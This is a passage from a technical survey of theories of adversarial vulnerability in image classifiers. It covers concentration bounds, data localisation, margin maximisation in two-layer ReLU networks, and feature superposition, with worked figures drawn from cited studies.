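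For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound, 1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the highest density of the class. (Their theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.) With U = 1, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs. That is 3% of the length of a typical 32×32 colour image and 0.45% of the length of a 224×224 one. But U = 1 describes images whose pixels are independent random numbers, which look like television static.

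Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images are generated from q independent Gaussian numbers, called latent variables, by a function that stretches distances by at most a factor L. They scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, about √q. If a classifier assigns no more than half of the generated images to any one class, then for more than 80% of the generated images, some perturbation of length 2L or less changes its prediction.

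Their proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent variables. The other classes hold at least half of the probability, so most latent vectors are within distance 2 of them, and g turns a step of length 2 into a change of at most 2L in the image. The relative size of this change is 2L/√q, which depends on the number of latent variables and not on the number of pixels. The perturbed image is also one that g can generate. For some classifiers, attackers can find smaller perturbations if they may use images that g cannot generate. Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any classifier so that these perturbations are smaller by at most a factor of 2. The modified classifier first moves each input to the nearest generated image.

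They compared this limit with trained networks, using generators with 100 latent variables. For CIFAR-10, the theory predicts that at least a quarter of inputs have a perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's length. The measured figure for two clean-trained networks was about 0.02%. For photographs of house numbers, the limit was 36% and the measured values were between 0.4% and 1.4%. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of how smooth the generator is. Even so, the limit is 25 to 500 times larger than the measured values, so it leaves most of the networks' fragility unexplained.

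### Data that occupy a tiny part of the space

All these bounds weaken when a class fills very little of the space, because its density is then very high. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that their argument still applies if a little noise is added to the data, which keeps the density finite. The resulting bound is weak, however. If a class lies on a surface of few dimensions and the noise moves each pixel by up to 0.05, the density is roughly 10^d, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.86√d. That is close to √d, the greatest length an image in the cube can have.

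Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalize this loophole in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They prove that if some classifier on the unit ball has robust error at most δ at radius ε, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−εd). This follows because high-dimensional sets lose almost all their volume when they shrink slightly, and the safe inputs of a class lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to it. If that region were the whole unit ball, the safe part would have a share (1 − ε)^d of its volume. At ε = 0.1 and d = 784, exp(−εd) is about 10⁻³⁴.

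They first called this property concentration. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed it localisation to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Their example is uniform data on a cube of side a < 1, which is localised because its volume, a^d, shrinks exponentially with d. But small volume alone doesn't give robustness. If two classes each fill half of the cube, Shafahi's argument still applies inside it, with every distance multiplied by a.

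The sufficient condition therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has most of its probability in its own set, and few of its inputs fall within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier that gives each set's label to everything within ε of it is then robust at radius ε, apart from those few inputs. Pal and colleagues give an example on the unit sphere, where the distance of one class's points from a fixed point P is uniform between 0 and 0.1, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. In any dimension, only 10% of the first class lies within 0.01 of the edge of its region. A single flat boundary separates the classes robustly, but Shafahi's bound is vacuous because the first class has infinite density at P.

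Pal and colleagues argue that natural images must be localised, since people classify them reliably under small perturbations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure this by fitting a box around each class and writing its volume as exp(−λd). For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. At these values, the cube bound guarantees nothing until the typical change per pixel exceeds about half of the full range at the lower resolution, and almost all of it at the higher. The attacks in the same study typically needed changes of only 0.1% to 1% of the range. The volumes are rough estimates, because each class had only 300 original images and the researchers had to generate 100 variants of each to fit the box. But even if λ were a hundred times too large, the bound would still guarantee nothing for perturbations as small as those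 attacks.

Other work uses the data's own distribution to estimate how far most inputs could be from a small set of errors. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and is at an average distance of 6.59 from an image, whereas a convolutional network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for such estimates in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined it. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, the refined method shows that concentration alone forces a robust error of at most 6.3%, compared with 18.1% in the earlier estimate. This result is for a per-pixel limit instead of an l2 limit, and a classifier that achieves this error may be impossible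 to learn. The result is still good evidence that concentration is a minor cause of fragility on these images.

### Clustered and sparse data

In the cluster model, the centres are far apart compared with the noise along the line between them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives a certified radius for a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest Gaussian cluster, allowing for each cluster's shape. When all clusters are equally likely and have the same round shape, this radius is the distance from the input to the nearest plane midway between two centres. For perpendicular centres of length √d, it is about √(d/2), give or take a few multiples of the noise σ. At d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the certified radius is about 71 for inputs of length 141, whereas a perturbation of about 10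 breaks the linear classifier that sums over 100 clusters. Like Frei and colleagues' hand-built network, this result shows that the data's geometry doesn't make every classifier vulnerable to such small perturbations.

The argument from errors still applies within each cluster, because Gaussian noise is concentrated. If a classifier gets 1% of a cluster's inputs wrong, then at least half of that cluster's inputs are within 2.33σ of an error. At σ = 1 and d = 10,000, this distance is 1.6% of the input's length, a fraction that falls as 1/√d if the error rate stays fixed. For the typical perturbation in a cluster to be as long as 10, the error rate there must be below about 10⁻²³. No test set could confirm a rate that low, although one is possible under the model. The bound needs the error rate within each cluster, not just the overall rate, since a classifier might get one cluster entirely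 wrong and the others right.

Noiseless sparse coding data lie on a union of subspaces, each spanned by s of the K feature directions. Pal and colleagues study a related case in which each class has its own low-dimensional subspace. Their classifier reconstructs the input from a few training points and predicts from the labels of those points. They prove that its prediction is constant over a region around the input.

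In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the label depends on a weighted sum of the coefficients, so the classes share subspaces. This limits how robust any accurate classifier can be. Shifting each of the s features present by about 1/s in the right direction changes the sum by about 1, which is typically enough to change the true label, and the total shift has length 1/√s. The limit therefore depends on s but not on d or K, and it is of the same order as the radius that Allen-Zhu and Li's thresholds protect. With s = 16 and K = 10,000, the limit is about 0.25 on inputs of length about 1, while the linear classifier that weighs all the features equally breaks at a perturbation of about 0.01.

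## The view that margin maximisation makes the network sum over all clusters

Robust classifiers exist for clustered data, so the data alone can't explain why clean-trained networks are fragile there. One explanation depends only on where training ends. With the usual classification losses, training moves a network's weights towards large-margin solutions. For clustered data, Vardi and colleagues and then Frei and colleagues proved that this tendency makes a two-layer ReLU network respond to every cluster at once. A perturbation of relative size about 1/√K then flips the prediction, as it does for the linear classifier that sums over K features.

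### Where training ends

Let q be the network's output on a training point multiplied by the point's label, so q is positive when the prediction is right. The exponential loss, e^(−q), and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), never reach zero. Even when the network classifies every training point correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the outputs, so the weights grow without limit.

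In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying every weight and bias by a positive number a multiplies the output by a². Theorists call a network homogeneous if its output scales by a^L for some power L, which is 2 here. This scaling doesn't change any prediction, so robustness depends only on the direction of the parameter vector θ, which lists all the weights and biases.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out which directions the parameters can approach during training. They track the normalised margin, which is the smallest q in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. If two training points have normalised margins of 0.1 and 0.2 and ‖θ‖^L = 100, their q values are 10 and 20, and the first point contributes about 22,000 times as much to the exponential loss. Training therefore depends almost entirely on the points with the smallest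 margins. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its difference from the true one shrinks to zero.

The limiting directions come from the maximum-margin problem in parameter space:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point x_i.

Lyu and Li proved that any direction θ keeps returning to is the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, which satisfies the problem's first-order conditions. At such a point, θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of y_i · N(x_i) with respect to the parameters. The weights λ_i are nonnegative, and only training points with a margin of exactly 1 can have a positive weight. A KKT point need not be a global or even a local optimum.

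This left open whether θ converges to one direction. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers, such as ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They bound each small change in the direction of θ by the increase in the smoothed margin, measured on a suitable scale. The margin has a finite limit, so the total change in direction is finite and the direction converges.

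Neither result requires a particular width or random initialisation, and neither requires the weights to stay near their initial values, as they do in the lazy regime. But for ReLU networks, both assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The homogeneity assumption also excludes skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and biases in deeper networks. The theory may hold more widely than its assumptions suggest. Ji and Telgarsky trained a version of AlexNet altered to be homogeneous and a standard DenseNet with skip connections and biases on CIFAR-10, and the normalised margins converged in both.

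Convergence is slow, so a network trained in the ordinary way may stop well short of its limiting direction. In a two-layer network, ‖θ‖ grows only as the square root of the logarithm of training time, so squaring the training time makes θ about 1.4 times as long. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and 0.0012 with a rate that rose as the loss fell.

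### A large margin is not a large distance

For a linear classifier without a bias, the normalised margin is the distance from the nearest training point to the decision boundary, so maximising one maximises the other. In a neural network the two differ, because the normalised margin is the output divided by a power of the parameter norm, while the distance is, to first order, the output divided by the length of its gradient with respect to the input.

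Lyu and Li point out that the normalised margin, divided by a Lipschitz constant, is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. They suggested that longer training might therefore make networks more robust, and found that robustness improved noticeably on both training and test images. This is consistent with the later theorems, because a network can become more robust as it trains and still end up far less robust than another network that fits the same data.

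Vardi and colleagues give an example with d training points of length √d, one along each coordinate axis, half with each label. They compare two networks that each have one neuron per training point and output exactly y_i on x_i. In both, neuron j has output weight y_j. Its input weights are 2x_j/d with bias −1 in the first network, and x_j/d with no bias in the second. The second network has smaller parameters, so its normalised margin is larger.

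It is also much less robust. On the input x_i, every neuron except the i-th receives zero, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch it on. If we add 4/d times the sum of all the negative training points to a positive x_i, neuron i still contributes 1, but the d/2 negative neurons now contribute −4/d each, or −2 in total, and the output becomes −1. This perturbation has length 2√2 in every dimension. In the first network, the other neurons receive −1, and no perturbation shorter than √d/2 can switch any of them on. At d = 10,000, where inputs have length 100, the perturbation has length 2.8 and the bound for the first network is 50.

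The biases account for most of the first network's extra parameter norm. At d = 10,000, its squared biases sum to 10,000 and its squared first-layer weights sum to 4. The biases set the thresholds that make this network robust, but their size puts it at a disadvantage when training favours a small ‖θ‖.

### Nearly perpendicular training points

The first theorem of Vardi and colleagues on trained networks concerns m training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two of them, and let c be the smaller of the two labels' shares of the data. If

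m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

then for every KKT point there is a single vector z, proportional to Σ y_i·x_i, with length at most of order √(d/(c²m)). Subtracting z from the positive training points and adding it to the negative ones flips the prediction on all m of them. With a fixed share of each label, this is a breaking radius of order √(d/m). A network with one thresholded neuron per training point classifies the same data and withstands perturbations of order √d.

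The limit on m is restrictive. If the points are exactly perpendicular, m can be at most about d/3, and at that value the breaking radius is a constant. Random points on the sphere have inner products of order √d, up to a logarithmic factor, so m must grow slightly more slowly than √d. At d = 10,000, the condition allows about a dozen random points. The proof's constant is also large. With equal numbers of each label, the proof bounds the perturbation's length by about 51·√(d/m), which is less than the length of the inputs only if m exceeds about 2,600.

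A corollary applies the limit only to the points that lie exactly on the margin, so the rest of the training set can be arbitrarily large. Frei and colleagues object that it is unclear in advance when this helps, because the number of points on the margin depends on the trained network.

Vardi and colleagues ran experiments on larger training sets. They drew points uniformly from the sphere in dimensions d from 100 to 1,000, gave them random labels, and trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 on m points, with m ranging from d^0.5 to d^1.5 (about 32,000 points at d = 1,000). To get near a KKT point, they kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. They then moved the training points along Σ y_i·x_i, summed over the points whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, and recorded the shortest step that flipped the predicted labels of all these points.

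This step was much shorter than √d for every size of training set. At least 92% of the training points were within 10% of the smallest margin, so one short vector flipped almost the whole set. The number of points on the margin was also far above the corollary's limit, so the theorems don't fully explain these results. The researchers conjecture that the limit can be relaxed considerably. With m = d, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the step.

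The experiment provides less evidence about whether a robust alternative existed. The hand-built network needs one neuron per training point, so at width 1,000 it does not cover the larger training sets. The labels were also random, so the networks could only memorise them.

### From training points to clusters

Frei and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this result. It concerns perturbations of training points, whereas people mostly care about new inputs, and it requires fewer training points than dimensions, so the shortage of data might be responsible for the fragility. They moved the condition from the training points to the cluster centres. With centres of length √d and noise of standard deviation 0 < σ ≤ 1, they assume that

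K · (p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest absolute inner product between two different centres.

Two inputs from the same cluster have an inner product of about d or more, while inputs from different clusters have, with high probability, an inner product of at most p + 4σ√d·ln d. The condition therefore limits an input's combined overlap with all the other clusters to about a tenth of its overlap with its own cluster.

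The training set must contain at least K·ln²d examples, enough to include every cluster. Its size must also stay below a limit that grows faster than any power of d, because an enormous sample would include noise large enough to move inputs into clusters with the other label. If each label has at least a fraction c of the clusters, then with high probability every KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But one vector z, of length at most of order √(d/(c²K)), flips the prediction on nearly all of them. With c fixed, the breaking radius is of order √(d/K), or 1/√K relative to the input.

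The theorem guarantees a small perturbation only if the share c is not too small and the number of clusters K is large. If only 10 of 1,000 clusters are positive, then c = 0.01 and the formula gives a radius of 3.2√d, which is longer than the inputs. With only a handful of clusters, a radius of order √(d/K) is still of order √d.

The robust network that Frei and colleagues build by hand for this data, with one neuron per cluster, is

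N(x) = Σ_j y_j · max(0, 4μ_j·x/d − 2),

where μ_j is the j-th centre. On an input from cluster j, neuron j receives about 4 − 2 = 2 and every other neuron receives about −2. Each neuron's weight vector has length 4/√d, so a perturbation of length √d/8 changes what it receives by at most ½, too little to switch any neuron on or off. When the noise is small, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also accurate and also needs a perturbation of order √d.

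### Why every cluster direction counts

For a two-layer network, the KKT conditions give each neuron's weights and bias explicitly:

w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i·y_i·x_i and b_j = v_j · Σ λ_i·y_i,

where both sums run over the training points on which neuron j is active. (A point exactly at the neuron's threshold counts with some fraction between 0 and 1.)

A neuron with a positive output weight v_j has a weight vector made of positive multiples of positively labelled training points and negative multiples of negatively labelled ones. For a neuron with a negative output weight, the signs are reversed. Moving the input against u = Σ y_q·μ_q, the sum of all the cluster centres signed by their labels, lowers the pre-activation of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises that of every neuron with a negative one. Neither kind can then raise the network's output. Large overlaps between clusters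 could prevent this, but the assumption rules them out.

For the network to fit a positive cluster with a margin of 1, the positive neurons must together have a substantial component along that cluster, because the other clusters contribute very little there. The same is true of the negative neurons and negative clusters, so all K directions appear in the weights with comparable total strength. Once the opposing neurons are on, moving a distance r against u lowers the output on a positive input by at least roughly (c/3)·r·√(K/d). The output starts no higher than 2, so an r of order √(d/K) is enough to make it negative.

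This would fail if the opposing neurons were far below their thresholds, as they are in the hand-built network. The KKT conditions prevent that in two ways. First, a training point enters a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it, so no neuron can have a large negative component along a cluster on which it is off. Second, the bias is tiny, because it uses the same coefficients as the weights, while a weight's effect on an input is also multiplied by about d, the input's squared length. In the hand-built network without noise, the coefficient is 4/d, so the KKT formula would give a bias of 4/d. At d = 1,000,000 that is 0.000004, far from the required −2. Any neuron that is off is therefore only slightly below its threshold, and the first part of the perturbation brings all the opposing neurons to their thresholds.

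Vardi and colleagues use the same two-stage argument, but they begin by proving that every training point lies exactly on the margin. When clusters are noisy, some points may not lie exactly on the margin, so Frei and colleagues add up the coefficients within each cluster instead.

A small calculation shows how summing over clusters helps maximise the margin. It uses 1,600 exactly perpendicular cluster centres in a million dimensions, with 800 centres per label and no noise. Each network in the table outputs 1 or −1 on every centre. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the function it computes, so the table uses the scaling that makes ‖θ‖² smallest.

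| Network | ‖θ‖² | Shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per cluster, with thresholds | 3,200 | 500 |
| One neuron per cluster, no thresholds | 3.2 | 35 |
| One neuron per label, no thresholds | 0.11 | 25 |

Dropping the thresholds makes ‖θ‖² a thousand times smaller. Merging the neurons that share a label shrinks it by a further factor of 28, because the sum of 800 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only √800 times as long as one of them. When both neurons of the merged network are on, its gradient has length √(K/d), the same as the linear classifier's. With slight corrections to its weights and biases, the merged network is a KKT point.

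### What the theorem gives at particular sizes

The assumption allows the most clusters when the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise is weak. With σ = 1/√d, the noise vector has length about 1 and the condition becomes K·(4·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4·ln d + 1)/10. This allows 26 clusters at d = 10,000 and about 1,780 at d = 1,000,000. The second column below uses 1,600.

| | d = 10,000, K = 26 | d = 1,000,000, K = 1,600 |
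|---|---|---|
| Length of the inputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| √(d/K), ignoring the theorem's constant | 20 | 25 |
| Guaranteed radius of the hand-built network, √d/8 | 12.5 | 125 |
| Breaking radius with the proof's constant, for c = ½ | 450 | 560 |

At d = 10,000, the perturbation that is supposed to break the trained network is larger than the one the robust network is guaranteed to withstand, so the theorems show no gap in robustness between the two networks. At d = 1,000,000, the trained network seems to break at a fifth of the robust network's guaranteed radius.

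That comparison ignores the constant, which the theorem's order notation omits. The proof gives a length of at least (9/c)·√(d/K). The 9 is the drop in output, which may be from 2 to −1, divided by a factor of 1/3 in the guaranteed slope. With the proof's figures, the breaking radius in the second column is 560, more than half the length of the inputs and well above 125. In the first column it is 450, longer than the distance of about 141 between two centres, so the bound is uninformative there. Even with equal numbers of each label and very little overlap between clusters, K would have to exceed about 20,700 before the proven breaking radius fell below √d/8.

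Both proven bounds are loose, however. With noise this weak, the hand-built network withstands perturbations of nearly √d/2, which is 50 at d = 10,000. The KKT network with one neuron per label breaks at about √(d/K), or 20. So this KKT network is less robust than the hand-built one even at the smaller size, although the general theorem doesn't establish this.

Stronger noise makes the assumption much harder to satisfy. At σ = 1, it holds for two perpendicular clusters only when d reaches about 1.4 million, and for 1,600 clusters only when d reaches about 3.4 trillion. K can still grow as √d, up to logarithmic factors, but with noise this strong the theorem doesn't apply to any network that anyone has trained.

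The assumption also makes the data linearly separable, so the linear classifier with weight vector u gets nearly every input right. A trained network's resemblance to this classifier is perhaps less surprising when the classifier already solves the task. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the results hold for many more clusters, including cases that no linear classifier can solve. Proving this would give stronger evidence that margin maximisation, rather than the simplicity of the task, produces the fragility. Vardi and colleagues also leave open whether the results extend to deeper networks and whether other optimisation methods lead to robust networks.

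### One perturbation for every input and every network

Attackers of image classifiers often find universal perturbations, single vectors that change a network's prediction on many different images. They also find transferable perturbations, which are computed for one network but also fool others. Both phenomena follow directly from these theorems.

The perturbation z is universal because it is a multiple of Σ y_q·μ_q whichever cluster the input comes from. Only the sign changes, since an attacker subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. The same vector works on every cluster because the labels and the sign of each neuron's output weight determine the signs of that neuron's components along the clusters. An input from one cluster is therefore vulnerable to perturbation along all the others.

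The perturbation z transfers between networks because it doesn't depend on their trained weights. Two networks with different widths and random initialisations may reach different KKT points, but the sign pattern is the same in both. In the earlier theorem, z is built from the training points, so it transfers between networks trained on the same examples. In the theorem on clusters, z is built from the cluster centres, so it also works on a network trained on a fresh sample from the same clusters.

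Random ReLU networks are fragile in a different way, because the single vector that flips a network's prediction on most inputs comes from that network's own weights. These vectors are nearly perpendicular for two networks with independent random weights, so an attack on one would do little to the other. If perturbations transfer between networks with different starting weights, they more likely come from something the networks learned from the data.

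## The view that packing more features than dimensions creates the weakness

The theorems on sparse features and clusters assume directions that are perpendicular or nearly so, which usually means no more features than dimensions. Many interpretability researchers suspect that real networks represent far more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with others, and an attacker may be able to add up many of these small effects. On this account, fragility depends on the number of features per dimension.

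### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores the values f_1, …, f_K of K features as h = Σ f_i·w_i, where each w_i is a unit vector. To read feature j, a later layer computes

w_j·h = f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i·(w_i·w_j).

The last sum is the interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but at most m directions can all be perpendicular to each other.

Sparse inputs keep the interference small. Suppose the target feature overlaps with N = 400 others, and each inner product is 0.1 or −0.1. If an input contains five of those others at strength 1 and the signs are random, the interference is typically about 0.22 and never exceeds 0.5. A ReLU with a threshold of ½ removes it.

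An attacker can change all 400 at once. Changing each of N features by t takes a perturbation of length t·√N. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the reading moves by 0.1·t·N. At a fixed length r, t is r/√N, so the reading moves by 0.1·r·√N. For unequal overlaps, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives r times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. With r = 0.3:

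| Overlapping features N | Change in each feature | Change in the target's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.015 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the network would detect a feature that is absent, although no feature has changed by more than 0.015. If the attacker had put the whole perturbation into the target feature, the reading would have moved by only 0.3 and stayed below the threshold. The perturbation is about 13% as long as an input with five features.

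The table keeps every overlap at 0.1, but the number of dimensions limits how small the overlaps can be. The matrix W with columns w_1, …, w_K maps K perpendicular inputs of length 1 to K vectors of length 1 in only m dimensions, so it must stretch some inputs. As a result, a feature's squared overlaps with all K features, itself included, sum to at least K/m on average, and to exactly K/m if the directions are evenly spread. In that case, a perturbation of length r can move any reading by r·√(K/m), so moving a reading by 1 takes a perturbation of length √(m/K).

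This dependence is weak. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the perturbation needed is 0.32, compared with 1 without packing. The linear classifier that weighs 10,000 perpendicular features equally breaks at 0.01. If the number of features and the width grow in proportion, the length √(m/K) doesn't change.

The amplification also depends on where the features are packed. Inside the layer, changing w_j·h by 1 takes a step of length 1 no matter how many directions overlap, so the extra effect comes from the map that packs the features. If the features already overlapped in the input, an input perturbation of length r could change such a dot product by at most r. The toy-model experiments that follow give the network one feature, or one piece of evidence for a class, per input coordinate, so the packing happens inside the network.

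### The toy model that started the idea

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress sparse features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b).

Without superposition, the row of WᵀW that reconstructs the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition it is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can use the small entries to choose which other features to change. More data may not remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

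They limited attacks to an l2 norm of 10% of the average input norm. They had trouble finding attacks on very sparse inputs with gradient descent because the ReLUs were off 99% of the time, a case of gradient masking. So they calculated the best attack on each output feature from the weights and kept the most harmful one.

As the features became sparser and the network packed in more of them, its vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition. The vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension, estimated as the sum of the squared entries of W divided by m. This may be because, as calculated above, the squared error on the attacked feature grows in proportion to K/m at a fixed attack length. The estimate works only because the learned directions have lengths close to 1. In an ordinary ReLU classifier, multiplying one layer's weights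 by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the estimate without changing any prediction.

These networks reconstruct their input instead of classifying it, so the experiment measures the damage at one attack length, not the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. In their experiments, adversarial training eliminated superposition only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's norm.

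### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this experiment and argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and varied the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.1. The attack's size was again 10% of the average input norm, but they added a little noise to avoid gradient masking and then took one gradient step. Vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the original calculated attack, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

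Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dropped noticeably when the networks arranged their features in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions. The linear calculation doesn't predict this drop, because its result for evenly spread directions depends only on K/m. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension.

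This experiment intervenes on sparsity, and only indirectly on superposition. Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are on. The average input norm also falls from about 5.8 to about 1.8 over the range of sparsity, so the sparsest networks faced attacks only about a third as long, which should make them look more robust too. Both effects work against the upward trend, so it is probably real, but something else about sparse data could still contribute to it.

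They also trained the toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, this made the networks less vulnerable and reduced superposition, with fewer features per dimension. In the examples they compared, the average overlap in the clean-trained network was about twice that in the adversarially trained one. These results don't establish that reducing superposition made the networks robust, and many were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

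For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either on clean images or against l2 perturbations of length 1, 3 or 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they fitted sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders approximated the more robust networks better, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. The intervention was again adversarial training, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. A robust network might also be easier to approximate simply because its activations are less complex. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also concludes that untested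 confounds limit what can be inferred about interference from this measure.

Gorton and Lewis also found that, in ResNet18, images attacked in many small steps activated up to 2.8 times as many of the autoencoders' learned directions as clean images did. They take this as a sign that attacks exploit interference. A one-step attack raised the number by at most about 30%. An autoencoder might also activate more directions for any unfamiliar input, with or without interference.

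Under a different measure of superposition, adversarial training does not always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also fitted sparse autoencoders, but they counted features by how evenly the activity was spread over the learned directions. If adversarial examples came from superposition, adversarial training should always reduce this count. It raised the count to as much as twice that of the clean-trained network with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten. The count fell in networks with 8 hidden units and rose in those with 512.

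Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the simple hypothesis, but this may be too strong for the wide networks. A layer with spare dimensions can add features without any of them overlapping, so a higher feature count need not mean more interference. The results do undermine Gorton and Lewis's inference that ResNet18 has less superposition when it is more robust.

### Classifiers with a narrow layer

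Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025. In their synthetic task, each input coordinate is evidence for one of K classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. A linear layer W_e compresses the input into an m-dimensional vector h, and a second linear layer scores class c as w_c·h. The networks reached over 95% accuracy. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct label.

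They prove that W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a) is the direction of the l2 perturbation that most increases the score of class b relative to class a. When feature directions overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. Attacks of length 0.2 found by repeated gradient steps had cosines between 0.92 and 0.97 with the predicted direction. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of a linear model and holds whether or not features overlap.

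The theorem gives a direction but not a length. For this linear network, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the score gap divided by the length of W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a), but Stevinson and colleagues don't bound that ratio for trained networks. None of the work supporting this view proves a breaking radius or a certified radius, and the survey by Shi and colleagues lists only the result on direction. The length √(m/K) derived above applies to moving a single reading under idealised overlaps, and hasn't been proved for trained networks.

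The better evidence comes from changing the width. When m equalled K, the networks learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any tested size. With more classes than dimensions, accuracy under attacks of size 0.2 fell steeply:

| Width of the narrow layer | K/m = 1 | K/m = 2 | K/m = 3 | K/m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| m = 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

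This comes closer to a causal test, because the researchers set the number of classes and the width themselves. But the ratio K/m isn't the whole explanation, since the wider networks did better at ratios of 2 and above.

Overlap alone also doesn't make this task vulnerable. If three class directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, they overlap, but each class's score is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half of the total evidence. The class with the most evidence still has the highest score, so no attack can succeed without changing the correct label. But with fewer than K − 1 dimensions, no linear network can classify every possible input correctly. So in most of the table, packing is accompanied by errors that training could not have removed.

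The researchers inserted a layer of m dimensions just before the class scores in vision transformers that classify images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they compared each attack's effect on the other classes' scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 at m = 2 and fell to 0.16 at m = 10, so the overlaps predict the shape of the attack well when the layer is narrow.

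They don't predict how well the attack works. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, an l2 norm of at most 0.43, or a little over 1% of a typical image's length. It cut accuracy from 57.6% to 11.5% at m = 2, and from 89.1% to 13.8% at m = 10, where the overlaps were much smaller. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a symptom of reduced capacity. But widening this layer to one dimension per class left the network about as fragile. Superposition in earlier layers could be responsible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

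### Perpendicular features are fragile too

In Allen-Zhu and Li's main result, clean training produces a fragile network even though the feature directions are perpendicular and there are no more of them than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues find the same fragility with perpendicular clusters. So superposition isn't necessary for small perturbations to work. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, so these results conflict only with Gorton and Lewis's stronger suggestion that it may be the primary cause of all adversarial examples.

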